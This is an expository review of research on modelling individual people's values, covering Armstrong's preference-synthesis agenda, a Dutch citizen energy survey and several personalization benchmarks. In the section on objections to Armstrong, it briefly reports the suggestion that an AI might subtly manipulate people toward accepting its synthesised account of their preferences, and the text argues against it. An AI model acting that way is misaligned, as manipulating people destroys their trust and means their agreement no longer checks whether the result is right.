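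Choices are only an indirect sign of values, since a smoker can keep choosing cigarettes without valuing smoking. Reasons are a more direct sign because, on Scheffler's account, valuing something includes a tendency to treat it as a reason. Liscio and colleagues apply this idea by giving values found in a participant's written reasons priority over values inferred from choices alone. But a tendency doesn't show every time, so a value's absence from one written reason is only weak evidence that the person doesn't hold it.

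Much of Scheffler's work concerns reasons that come from a person's own projects and relationships, as Porter (2011) explains in a review of *Equality and Tradition*. The resident whose brother installs solar panels has a reason of this kind. A researcher who classifies the resident's rationale as either sustainability or cost will misdescribe her, even if she has been completely honest.

### Armstrong's plan for one person's preferences

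Armstrong later proposed a way to supply the missing assumptions, in a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. He bases the preferences on people's thoughts instead of their behaviour. The basic unit is the *partial preference*, which someone has when they imagine two versions of a situation that differ in one respect and compare them, as in wishing to be rich rather than poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption gets around the impossibility result because people who behave alike can still think differently.

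Asking people about their partial preferences can create preferences that weren't there before, so Armstrong would use short hypothetical questions that don't put people in an unusual frame of mind. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious. Each partial preference also has a weight for its intensity. A program groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies might do charity work and play aggressive online games.

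People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose someone's wish to keep some money has a weight of 3, and her wish to give it away has a weight of 2. A mild wish to be more generous might raise the 2 to 2.4, which would still leave her keeping the money, while a strong one might raise it to 4, and she would give it away. Some meta-preferences, such as wanting one's values to be simple, are about the method itself and can change how the program combines the rest. Armstrong has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

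The plan corrects people's factual mistakes but not their morals. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected. The program would keep the wishes for happiness and respect but discourage the relationship. It would not remove the bigotry from a bigot's utility function.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that the reason to use a utility function is stability, because people with inconsistent preferences can lose out through their own choices. Armstrong does not aim for *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their preferences until they fit their meta-preferences. Very simple preferences reach that state most easily, so pursuing it could discard much of what a person cares about.

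### Objections to the plan, and Armstrong's answers

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is hard to deal with. When an elected leader turns authoritarian, for example, citizens may see a tyranny to resist or a democratic process to endure, and many have no settled preference because they have never considered such a case. One reader of the agenda raised a similar problem. This reader valued positive conscious experience but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet solve the problem and replied that it belonged to another part of the plan, which works out what people's concepts refer to, but this leaves the problem just as hard.

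*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic critic, objects that the plan relies too much on parts designed by hand. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced such parts with larger models and more computing power. The critic also suspects that eliciting partial preferences hides much of the difficulty, and distrusts meta-preferences because people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous in practice. In the interview, Armstrong likewise called identifying people's mental models the most important part of the project, because it defines the pieces that the rest of the project combines.

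But the same critic points out that a large model trained only to predict a person may not describe her in terms she would use. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs as they are will make much the same choices today. If good artificial organs become available, the one who wants health may accept them and the other may refuse. Another reader suggested that the system search for cases where plausible accounts of a person imply different choices, then ask the person about those cases. The critic replied that people give contradictory and poorly considered answers about unfamiliar cases.

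Some readers asked how anyone could be confident that the result captures what people care about. Armstrong replied, in part, that people have strong, general preferences against disasters, and that these are included in the sum with their other preferences. This gives some protection against gross errors, but the result could still be moderately wrong about someone's priorities.

One reader argued that people have no "actual preferences" to check the result against, because preferences exist only in somebody's model of a person. Armstrong largely accepts this, and so speaks of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. That leaves the person's own reaction as one of the few checks available. Armstrong expects most people to reject a machine's statement of what they really want, and suggests involving them in constructing it. Armstrong also raised the possibility that an AI might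 subtly manipulate people towards the result, if we were confident that it was safe. A reader asked why people shouldn't change the result instead, and warned that discovering the manipulation would destroy their trust. The reader has the better argument, because a person's agreement is no evidence that the result is right if the AI manipulated them into agreeing.

Armstrong treats combining different people's preferences as a separate problem. Adding up everyone's utilities causes trouble when people have preferences about how others live. If 99 residents would each gain 1 from seeing the hundredth follow their religion, and she would lose 50 by following it, total utility is higher if she is made to follow it. But ignoring all preferences about other people would also discard the wish that others have basic rights. Armstrong suggests removing only anti-altruistic preferences, such as wanting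 others to suffer, but admits that these are hard to identify. For example, wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have less. The rule might also fail to protect the hundredth resident if her neighbours sincerely believe that their religion would be good for her.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

A model that describes someone by their values needs to specify what each value means in a given setting and how much the person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate the two in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A *grounding function* scores each option on each value, and a set of weights combines the scores.

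Their example has two routes. The city-centre route is quick but congested, and scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. The highway scores −2.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6, and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway, although it scores worse on efficiency, the value she weights more heavily.

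An error in the weights can make a model rank her routes wrongly. If a model gave efficiency four times the weight of sustainability, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the model would put the city route first. An error in meaning can have the same effect. If the model's weights are correct but it scores the highway's sustainability at −1.5, the highway totals −5.7 and the city route again comes first.

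Fitting the weights to her actual choice can hide the error in meaning. To predict that she takes the highway, a program has to give efficiency less than 1.67 times the weight of sustainability. The prediction is then right, but the model understates how much she cares about efficiency. Even correct weights are easy to misread, because they depend on units. If the researchers halved the unit of time, every efficiency score would double, so her efficiency weight would halve and equal her sustainability weight.

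Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program learns what each value means from comparisons of how well two trips serve it. It then adjusts the weight given to each value until a simulated driver uses the same roads as the observed one. The method assumes that a trip's score is the sum of the scores of its parts, that drivers combine values by a weighted sum, and that they consider anything else only to break ties. It also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. The researchers acknowledge that this last assumption can fail, since fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal split of the work.

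They tested the method on simulated drivers, whose true weights they knew, in a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai's. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program learned the meanings of these values almost perfectly and reproduced the driver's routes exactly, but on average it gave sustainability a weight of 0.148, comfort 0.405 and efficiency 0.447. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so the driver's routes couldn't separate efficiency from sustainability. With the wrong weights, the program also misranked about 5 percent of randomly chosen pairs of routes.

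The program did much better in a simulated firefighting task, where good professional practice can conflict with saving as many people as possible. The weights it inferred were within about 0.002 of the true ones. This suggests that researchers who want to learn someone's priorities should look for situations where that person's values conflict. Real people will be harder to describe than these simulated agents, which followed the assumed rule exactly.

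### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences miss the content of values, and they don't think adding scores for values such as honesty or helpfulness fully solves the problem. Judging whether an act helped someone requires working out what that person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to it. A score based on a few observable features can easily miss this. Promise-keeping is also hard to represent with rewards that add up moment by moment, because whether today's act keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

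They also argue that people can't always put their values on one scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equal. Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one option, for example by adding a hundred pounds a year to her income abroad. If she still prefers neither, a single number for each option can't represent her view. Unequal numbers would mean that she had a preference from the start, and with equal numbers the extra money would have made her prefer moving.

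One could reply that people have to choose anyway. She will either stay or leave, and Armstrong's plan is to look for her own exchange rate between freedom and security. This reply is good if the aim is to predict what she will do, but less convincing as a description of her values if, as Nozick held, she partly sets the rate by deciding.

Another reply is to keep the numbers but give up the single scale. A model can store a separate score for each value and leave two options unranked when each is better in some respect. Staying might score 9 on freedom and 2 on security, while leaving scores 1 on freedom and 8 on security. Raising the 8 to 8.1 would still leave them unranked. Such a model often can't recommend either option, which is a drawback for a council that has to act. But telling the woman deciding whether to emigrate that her values don't settle the question may be more accurate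 than recommending an option.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, combines these evaluations where she can, and then decides. Someone considering emigration might combine them by weighing freedom against security, by always putting one above the other, or by insisting on enough money for food and rent and then choosing the freest country that offers it. This model is probably closer to how people think than a fixed weighted sum, but it leaves researchers with more to infer, because two people who both emigrate may have combined their values in different ways.

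Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about what people's values mean to them. They suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from human writing how people commonly use words such as "helpful". Common usage is a reasonable starting point for most people, but someone who means something unusual by "fair" would still have to explain what they mean.

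## A citizen survey: ranking a person's values from choices and written reasons

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they wanted from its energy policy and let them explain why. It hoped to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) used the answers to rank each participant's values, and Liscio and colleagues later extended the work. The main methods follow Scheffler in giving a participant's reasons priority over their choices when the two conflict.

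The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. Participants could then write a reason for each policy they had given points to, and 876 people wrote 3,229 reasons. Four annotators marked the words that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18 values.

To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers ranked only five of these values, each with at least 250 mentions. They left out "necessity", the view that certain technical steps are needed, despite its 431 mentions, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. The five values account for 2,098 of the annotators' 4,433 labels, so the rankings leave out more than half of them. The missing values include fair sharing of benefits and burdens (185 mentions), equality (113), trust (112) and responsibility (106). A participant who cared most about fairness therefore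 gets a ranking that doesn't include it, although the methods would also work with a longer list.

### The value-option matrix

To infer values from points, the researchers need to know which values each policy serves. They use a *value-option matrix*, a grid with a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 where it isn't. This matrix has the same role as the grounding function in the route example above. It initially has a 1 for a value and a policy if the annotators found that value at least 20 times in people's reasons for supporting the policy. The table gives the number of mentions.

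| Policy | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 90 | 50 | 349 | 80 | 35 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 85 | 29 | 40 | 131 | 305 |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 102 | 11 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 85 | 269 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
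| 5. Energy storage | 12.96 | 89 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 6. Become a major national supplier | 4.71 | 58 | 47 | 3 | 31 | 16 |

Everyone starts with the same matrix, so each person's estimate begins as a summary of the population. The cut-off also discards a lot of information. Leadership gets a 1 for both of the first two policies, although it has 349 mentions for one and 40 for the other. Self-determination gets a 1 for energy storage with 20 mentions, but would have got a 0 with 19.

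All five values have a 1 for policies 1 and 2, which together received more than half of the points. Points for these policies therefore raise every value equally and don't help rank them. Someone who gave all 100 points to the municipality would have all five values tied, even though leadership accounts for 349 of the 604 mentions for that policy.

### Five ways to rank one person's values

Method C uses only choices. It scores each value by adding up the points the person gave to every policy where that value has a 1. In the researchers' example, a participant gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for all six policies, so it scores 100. Cooperation has a 1 for policies 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. Nature and landscape scores 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

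Now suppose she writes only one sentence, saying that she supports the market policy because somebody has to take charge, and the annotators label it "leadership". Method M ranks values only by how often they appear in her written motivations, so it puts leadership first and leaves the other four tied.

In method MC, motivations override choices. She names leadership in her sentence, but three values rank above it in the choice-based ranking. The method treats these three as irrelevant to her support for policy 3, changes any 1s they have for that policy to 0s, and adds up the points again.

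| Value | Choices only (C) | After one sentence about leadership (MC) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100, first | 70, tied for first |
| Cooperation | 80, second | 50, fourth |
| Nature and landscape | 70, third | 70, tied for first |
| Leadership | 60, fourth | 60, third |
| Self-determination | 30, fifth | 30, fifth |

Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points from policy 3. Leadership rises from fourth to third without gaining any points, and cooperation drops from second to fourth. Nature and landscape, which she never mentioned, is now tied for first. It loses no points because it already had a 0 for policy 3.

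Method MC only changes 1s to 0s, so it can't link a policy to a new value. Suppose her sentence had supported the market policy because of nature and landscape. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation would again lose 30 points, but nature and landscape would keep its 0 for that policy. The final scores would be the same as if she had written about leadership, and her 30 points would still count towards leadership, which she didn't mention. The papers describe the method as removing values that appear in none of a person's motivations, but the printed algorithm has no such check, so it could remove a value that she names in the same sentence.

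Method TB uses motivations only to break ties. If someone gives the policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If she mentions cooperation but not leadership in her motivations, the method ranks cooperation higher.

Method MO detects conflicts between the motivations for different policies. Suppose the first participant had instead supported policy 1 because of leadership and policy 2 because of self-determination. The first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. Method MO treats each value as relevant only to the policy she named it for, so self-determination gets a 0 for policy 1 and leadership gets a 0 for policy 2. Leadership falls from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, but the order of the five values stays the same.

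Liscio and colleagues also ran MO, MC and TB in that order as a combined method. They tried putting MC first but kept the original order because it gave consistently better results. The published result may therefore slightly overstate how well the combined method performs.

### Agreement with human readers

To test the rankings, the researchers used two evaluators who knew about values research and this survey but not how the five methods worked. The evaluators read a participant's points and written reasons, then compared up to four pairs of values for that participant. For each pair, they could put either value first, call them equal, or answer "I do not know", which they did in 281 of their 1,047 answers.

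Where the two evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as method C. Method M did nearly as well, MC also beat C, and MO did slightly worse than C. The methods that relied most on motivations also did best when the researchers compared the methods with each evaluator's answers separately.

Much of this gap is due to the weakness of method C. Because cost-effectiveness has a 1 for every policy, C ranks it first or tied for first whatever a person chooses. The evaluators agreed on 122 comparisons, so even if the combined method had matched all of them, C would have matched only about 46, or 38 percent, compared with a third for random guessing among the three possible answers. A version of C that used the number of mentions instead of a cut-off might have done much better, but the researchers did not test one. They also chose pairs of values from rankings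 on which the methods differed, so the ratio does not describe performance on ordinary pairs.

The two evaluators gave the same answer in only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, or 45 percent. Their kappa was 0.247, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed about 27 percent of the time by chance. Using only the comparisons they agreed on removes some of their individual bias, but it probably also favours participants whose written reasons were especially clear.

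More fundamentally, the evaluators and the motivation-based methods relied on the same text. If a participant wrote about leadership because it sounded respectable, the annotators would label it, method M would rank leadership highly, and the evaluators would probably agree. The test can show that a method's rankings match how readers interpret people's reasons, but not that the reasons are true. Participants never saw or corrected their own rankings. The researchers also didn't test whether a ranking could predict how many points a participant gave to a policy withheld from the model.

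The reasons may also partly repeat the choices. More than three quarters of the mentions of leadership come from support for the policy in which "the municipality takes the lead", and 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination come from support for "residents do it themselves". People may have picked these policies because of those values, or the wording of the policies may have led them to mention those values.

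### Different methods, different conclusions

The combined method and method M matched the evaluators about equally well, but a council could draw different conclusions from them. On average, M ranks leadership first, significantly ahead of cost-effectiveness, while the combined method ranks cost-effectiveness first and leadership fourth. The combined method still relies on the starting matrix, in which cost-effectiveness gets points from all six policies and leadership from only three.

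The combined method reduces the average number of 1s in a person's matrix from 21 to 15.71. The remaining entries all come from the population, including the nine 0s, which no participant can change. For example, participants mentioned self-determination sixteen times in support of becoming a major national supplier, but the matrix can never count that policy towards self-determination. A participant with an unusual reason therefore gets a less accurate ranking than one whose reasons are common. Critics find the same weakness in pooled models, although the researchers produce a separate ranking for each person.

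Liscio and colleagues mention other possible starting points, such as participants' own reports of their values, separate matrices for demographic groups, or estimates from an earlier consultation. They also suggest replacing the 1s and 0s with comparisons between every pair of values.

The results also changed between the two papers. Siebert and colleagues reported that the combined method matched the evaluators 3.31 times as often as choices alone, with the same numbers of comparisons and agreements. Their average ranking put self-determination last, while the later paper puts it third, though not significantly ahead of leadership or cooperation. The starting matrices differ in only one cell. The earlier paper gave cooperation a 1 for large-scale generation, although its 17 mentions fall short of the cut-off. That difference doesn't easily explain why self-determination moved ahead of leadership.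 Liscio and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could investigate the change.

### When choices and reasons conflict

Conflicts between choices and reasons can be useful data, because they show where a model's estimate of someone's values may be wrong. Liscio and colleagues measured these conflicts by comparing each person's ranking from method C with their ranking from method M. For every pair of values, the distance between the rankings goes up by 2 if they put the two values in opposite orders, and by 1 if the values are tied in only one ranking. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20. The average distance was 8.0, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

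Two unrelated rankings without ties would differ by 10 on average. The distance of 8.0 overstates the disagreement, because some of it comes from people who wrote very little. The participant who wrote one sentence about leadership has a distance of 12. Half of this is real disagreement, because leadership ranks above three values in one ranking and below them in the other. The other half comes from the four values she didn't mention, which tie in method M but not in method C. Someone who mentioned none of the five values would have a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties, even though nothing they wrote contradicted their choices.

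Even a real conflict can have several causes. The annotators or a computer program may have misread the sentence, in which case the participant could correct the label. She may have left out a reason that seemed too obvious to mention. Or her behaviour may differ from the values she sincerely holds, which psychologists call the value-action gap. Method MC doesn't distinguish between these cases and always assumes that the matrix was wrong about her.

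The labels can also leave out a conflict between values. A resident might support large wind farms even though she thinks they will spoil the landscape. The council could learn from this how much weight she gives to nature and landscape, but the annotators marked only values that supported the chosen policy. Liscio and colleagues suggest that future versions should also record values that count against the chosen policy.

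*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) suggests that many apparent conflicts come from how researchers measure the options. The study used records from 1,396 people who first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as safety and creativity, and then rated different AI models' answers to the same question from 1 to 100. If stated priorities guide ratings, someone who cares more than others about safety should reward safer answers more strongly.

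Chen and colleagues first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of phrases expressing caution for safety. With this measure, people's priorities made almost no difference to their ratings. The average effect was 0.08 points for a typical difference in both the priority and the feature, which could easily be chance. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of how safe or creative each AI model was, the effect rose to 0.93 points, which is still small but statistically clear. A researcher with only the first measure would have concluded that people's stated priorities didn't affect their ratings. The value-option matrix could create false conflicts in the same way if a participant doesn't see a policy as the matrix describes it.

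Longer answers generally got higher ratings, but less so from people whose written comments in other conversations had asked for shorter ones. People's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this difference. Free text may therefore be most useful for preferences that a fixed list leaves out, though the simple rules that Chen and colleagues used found only about a fifth of such requests.

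### Why the follow-up questions didn't help

Liscio and colleagues tested their plan to question the participants with the largest conflicts first. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to recognize the five values in written reasons, starting with labelled reasons from a tenth of the participants. In each round, the program picked 39 more people whose choice-based and motivation-based rankings differed most. The researchers then retrained the model with the annotators' labels for these people's reasons, as if the participants had supplied the correct labels.

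They compared this with choosing 39 people at random, and with choosing the reasons for which the model's predictions were least certain. All three strategies improved the model quickly and came close to its best performance after using about 30 percent of the available reasons. The targeted strategy was no better than random selection at recognizing values or estimating people's rankings.

One explanation is that the targeted strategy tended to pick people who had written little, because their many ties produced large distances. Each round therefore gave the model fewer new examples. Liscio and colleagues also suggest the distance may be a poor guide when large distances are so common.

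The trial does not show whether asking participants would help. Replacing the model's labels with the annotators' can fix a sentence the model misread, but a real participant could also have said that she forgot to mention cost, that the matrix was wrong about a policy, or that she wanted to move some of her points. Liscio and colleagues propose this kind of exchange for future consultations. It could correct the model and also prompt people to reflect on their values.

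Recognizing the values automatically may be less of an obstacle. The model's best score was 0.64 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false labels, but rankings based on its labels differed from those based on the annotators' labels by only 1.88 out of 20 on average. This difference is probably too low, because the researchers had trained the model on the same reasons.

### What researchers have done with the rankings since

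Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the wider project, which Liscio's team calls value inference, into three steps. Researchers first find the values that matter to a group, then estimate each member's priorities, and finally combine those priorities. The survey papers concentrate on the second step. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used the resulting estimates for the third step, in the group agreements described above, and treated them as the participants' own value systems.

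Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues rely on the estimates more than the survey justifies. They treat a matrix as one person's view of how each policy relates to each value, although most of it comes from the shared starting point. They also measure how well an agreement serves someone by its closeness to that person's estimated values. If the estimate is wrong, a participant could seem well served by an agreement that repeats the error. The reported improvements therefore show that the method fits the estimates better than earlier methods do, but not that residents would prefer the agreements.

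### Newer methods that combine choices with reasons

Several research groups now add reasons to the pairwise comparisons used to train reward models. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare short stretches of simulated behaviour and can give several safety reasons for their preference. The reward model learns from labels that incorporate these reasons. The method is designed to make an AI system behave safely, so it does not rank anyone's values.

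Reasons can also stop a reward model from learning the wrong lesson from a comparison. In one test in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the background colour during training always indicates which robot behaviour a simulated judge prefers. The researchers then reverse the pattern, so a model that has learned to reward the colour scores the wrong behaviour higher. A stated reason about the task could prevent this. However, a program supplies the reasons, and it is more likely to name the factors that contributed most to the preference. A person might give a reason that played no part in their choice, whereas the program may name a secondary factor but never an irrelevant one.

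Collecting real reasons takes time. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 13 people wrote 1,378 reasons for their earlier choices between screen designs. This took each person about 3.5 to 5 hours, or two to three minutes per reason. Participants could change their minds as they wrote, but kept 92.7 percent of their choices. The reasons showed recurring differences between people, such as how they balanced simplicity against completeness. Few citizens would spend several hours on a council survey, and the Dutch participants who explained their choices wrote fewer than four reasons each.

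*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reduces the effort by having people check suggested reasons instead of writing their own. A language model lists possible reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas, then groups them into ten dimensions such as privacy, moral integrity and social harmony. Each participant makes 20 choices. After each choice, participants in the feedback groups see three statements about what it suggests they care about. Some can accept or remove each statement, and others can change its strength on a five-level scale.

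The program uses these answers to adjust the weights it infers from the person's choices. For example, if someone chooses to keep a secret but removes the statement that they care about privacy, the program attributes the choice less to privacy. This resembles method MC, except that the participant decides which explanation to reject.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the weights on held-out choices. Among the 450 people who judged moral dilemmas, accepting or removing statements improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points compared with using choices alone on the same ten dimensions. Changing the strength of the statements improved it by 2.3 points. The benefit of this feedback faded as the model learned from more choices.

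Predictions on the dilemmas were best when the feedback had less influence than the researchers gave it during the experiment. This is only limited evidence against letting reasons always override choices, as method MC does, because a model can predict a person's choices well and still misdescribe their values.

In a parallel experiment, 449 people chose between films. Changing the strength of the statements improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but accepting or removing them made no reliable difference (−0.7 points). People in the accept-or-remove group still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback over the one based only on their choices.

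## Prediction tests: a model of the person against a model of everyone

A personal model needs more data from each person than a pooled one, so it should predict that person's held-out judgments better to justify the extra data. It should be compared with a model that gives everyone the same answer to each question. Random guessing is too weak a baseline because most people hold the majority view on most questions, so a model can beat it without learning anything about the individual.

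What a method has to predict also matters. In some tests, it predicts people's values or their judgments of right and wrong. In others, it predicts which of two chatbot answers a user would prefer, and that preference often depends on tone, level of detail or subject matter. A method that succeeds at the second task may have learned nothing about anyone's moral priorities.

### Survey answers and the majority view

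Jiang and colleagues adapted the World Values Survey into a dataset called IndieValueCatalog, which holds the answers of 93,279 people in more than 70 countries to up to 253 questions each. The fine version keeps every answer option, such as feeling "very secure" or "quite secure", and the coarse version merges answers that point the same way. The researchers tested predictions for 800 respondents, using three sets of 39 held-out questions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

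| Method | Coarse answers | Fine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.37 | 27.87 |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.79 | 33.06 |
| GPT-4o with demographic details only | 60.31 | 40.69 |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.46 | 35.59 |
| The majority's answer for everyone | 64.95 | 48.70 |
| The majority's answer among the most similar respondents | 73.73 | 59.47 |
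| Llama 3.1 8B after training on the survey | 74.74 | 60.60 |

Even with 200 of a person's own statements, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that predicts the same answers for all 800 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten untrained models, scored 64.7 percent on the coarse answers, about the same as the rule.

But the majority rule has a large advantage because it uses tens of thousands of other people's answers to the same 39 questions, while GPT-4o has to estimate which answers are common. A fairer way to measure the value of personal information is to add it to both methods. On the coarse answers, the person's statements raise GPT-4o's score by 8.7 points, from 54.79 to 63.46. They raise the majority rule's score by 8.8 points, from 64.95 to 73.73, when the rule counts only the respondents who share the most statements with that person. Personal information therefore helps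 both methods about equally, and GPT-4o scores lower because it starts with a poor estimate of the average.

On the fine answers, the statements raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.5 points, less than demographic details did. The vote among similar respondents gained 10.8 points, so the statements evidently contained information that GPT-4o failed to use. Training largely fixed this problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.34 percent on the coarse answers before training and 74.74 percent after learning from 1,600 people's answers to each question. A vote among similar respondents scored 70.39 percent when limited to 1,600 people.

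How much the statements helped also depended on the topic. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious questions from 37.2 to 72.8 percent, and on questions about trust from 53.9 to 71.8 percent. On economic questions they made almost no difference (58.3 percent without them, 58.0 with them). A person's religious answers are probably more strongly correlated with each other than their economic answers are, so a few of them make the rest easier to predict.

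GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The two voting rules don't depend on any language model, so they remain a useful standard for newer ones. A model that scores below 65 percent on the coarse answers is worse than the average, and one that scores below 74 percent is missing information available from a simple count.

### Why the average is hard to beat, and whom it fails

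If a resident agrees with the majority on 65 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a rule that always predicts the majority answer scores 65. A personal model can improve on this only by departing from the majority, and it loses a point for each wrong departure. If the model departs on 30 questions and is right about 18 of them, it scores 65 + 18 − 12 = 71. If it is right about only 12, it scores 59. A model can contain real information about the resident and still score lower than the majority rule because it departs from the majority too readily.

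The majority rule is wrong exactly when the person disagrees with most people, so its 65 percent score doesn't help a council that wants to know how this resident differs from her neighbours. The overall score can also hide large differences between people. If half the residents agree with the majority on 80 percent of questions and half on 50 percent, the rule averages 65 percent. It does much worse than a coin toss for someone who agrees on only 30 percent.

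Regional differences in the survey follow a similar pattern. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate for respondents from Oceania, all of whom lived in New Zealand and whose answers were less varied than those from other continents. It was least accurate for South Americans. Training on people from around the world raised its accuracy by 18.2 points in South America and 12.5 points in Oceania.

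### Value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues tested how much of a person's record can fit into a short text, called a value profile. They split each person's ratings at random into two parts. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a profile from the first part, and Gemma 2 9B used it to predict the second, giving a probability for each possible rating. The researchers trained Gemma on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

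They also trained versions of Gemma that were given either the person's raw ratings, their demographic details or no personal information. The last version is a strong baseline because it has learned from other people's ratings which answers are common.

Sorensen and colleagues compared the versions using the same kind of penalty that developers use to fit reward models. A description's usable information is the amount by which it lowers the average penalty. Suppose the average penalty is 0.90 with no personal information, 0.70 with the raw ratings and 0.75 with the profile. The ratings then provide 0.20 of usable information and the profile provides 0.15, so the profile keeps 75 percent of the usable information in the ratings.

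On the four large datasets, the real profiles kept more than 70 percent. Profiles written by smaller models were less useful, and on a dataset of toxicity ratings they gave no clear benefit. Demographic details helped little except on a survey of American political opinions, where party politics predicted many answers.

Much of this information may describe groups more than individuals. Sorensen and colleagues also chose a few profiles from a pool of 100 and assigned each person the one that best fit their ratings. With only two profiles, the model kept 60 percent of the usable information in the toxicity ratings and 51 percent in the political opinions. With eight, it did about as well as it did when everyone had their own profile. For these datasets, a personal model might do little more than identify which of eight groups someone belongs to. Ratings of hate speech were harder to sort this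 way.

The fourth large dataset, ValuePrism, contains moral judgments generated by a language model rather than by people. Each judgment is based on what one stated value, such as honesty, implies about a situation, so each "rater" is a single value with a known description. Recovering one value from judgments based on it alone is easier than working out how a person balances several, so the good result on ValuePrism provides little evidence about people's moral priorities.

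### Judgments of everyday conflicts

Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, used real people's moral judgments. They collected comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their data cover the forum's eight most active commenters, each with between 1,782 and 2,857 judgments.

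SolAr is a method for finding the principles behind each person's comments. A language model first lists the values that conflict in each situation and records which one the commenter favoured. A program then groups similar descriptions into 111 general values. For example, "prioritizing girlfriend's plan to cook together" might count as an instance of a partner's emotional needs. For a new situation, the program finds five of the person's past comments that involved similar value conflicts. GPT-4o reads these and predicts whether the person will find the behaviour acceptable.

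The table compares SolAr with simpler ways of choosing the five comments. The scores are macro F1, which averages how well the model identifies "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts, so a model that always predicts the more common verdict scores badly. Situations count as controversial if fewer than 70 percent of commenters agreed.

| Comments that GPT-4o reads | All situations | Controversial situations |
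|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The person's comments on similar value conflicts (SolAr) | 78.1 | 60.6 |

SolAr's predictions are better than those based on other people's comments by 5.9 points overall and by 8.0 points on controversial cases, where the common view predicts one person's verdict least well. This is good evidence that these eight people differ morally in consistent ways that a model can use. However, Lee and Goldwasser did not report how well the majority verdict on each post would have predicted the person's own. A few unrelated comments by strangers may be a poor substitute for the majority verdict.

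Some of the improvement also comes from learning how lenient a person is. Two of the commenters called behaviour unacceptable less than 8 percent of the time. For these two, GPT-4o scored 64.5 when given other people's comments, 73.3 when given a random selection of their own, and 73.1 when given the ones SolAr chose by value conflict. Choosing by value conflict added nothing once GPT-4o had enough of their comments to show that they rarely condemned anyone.

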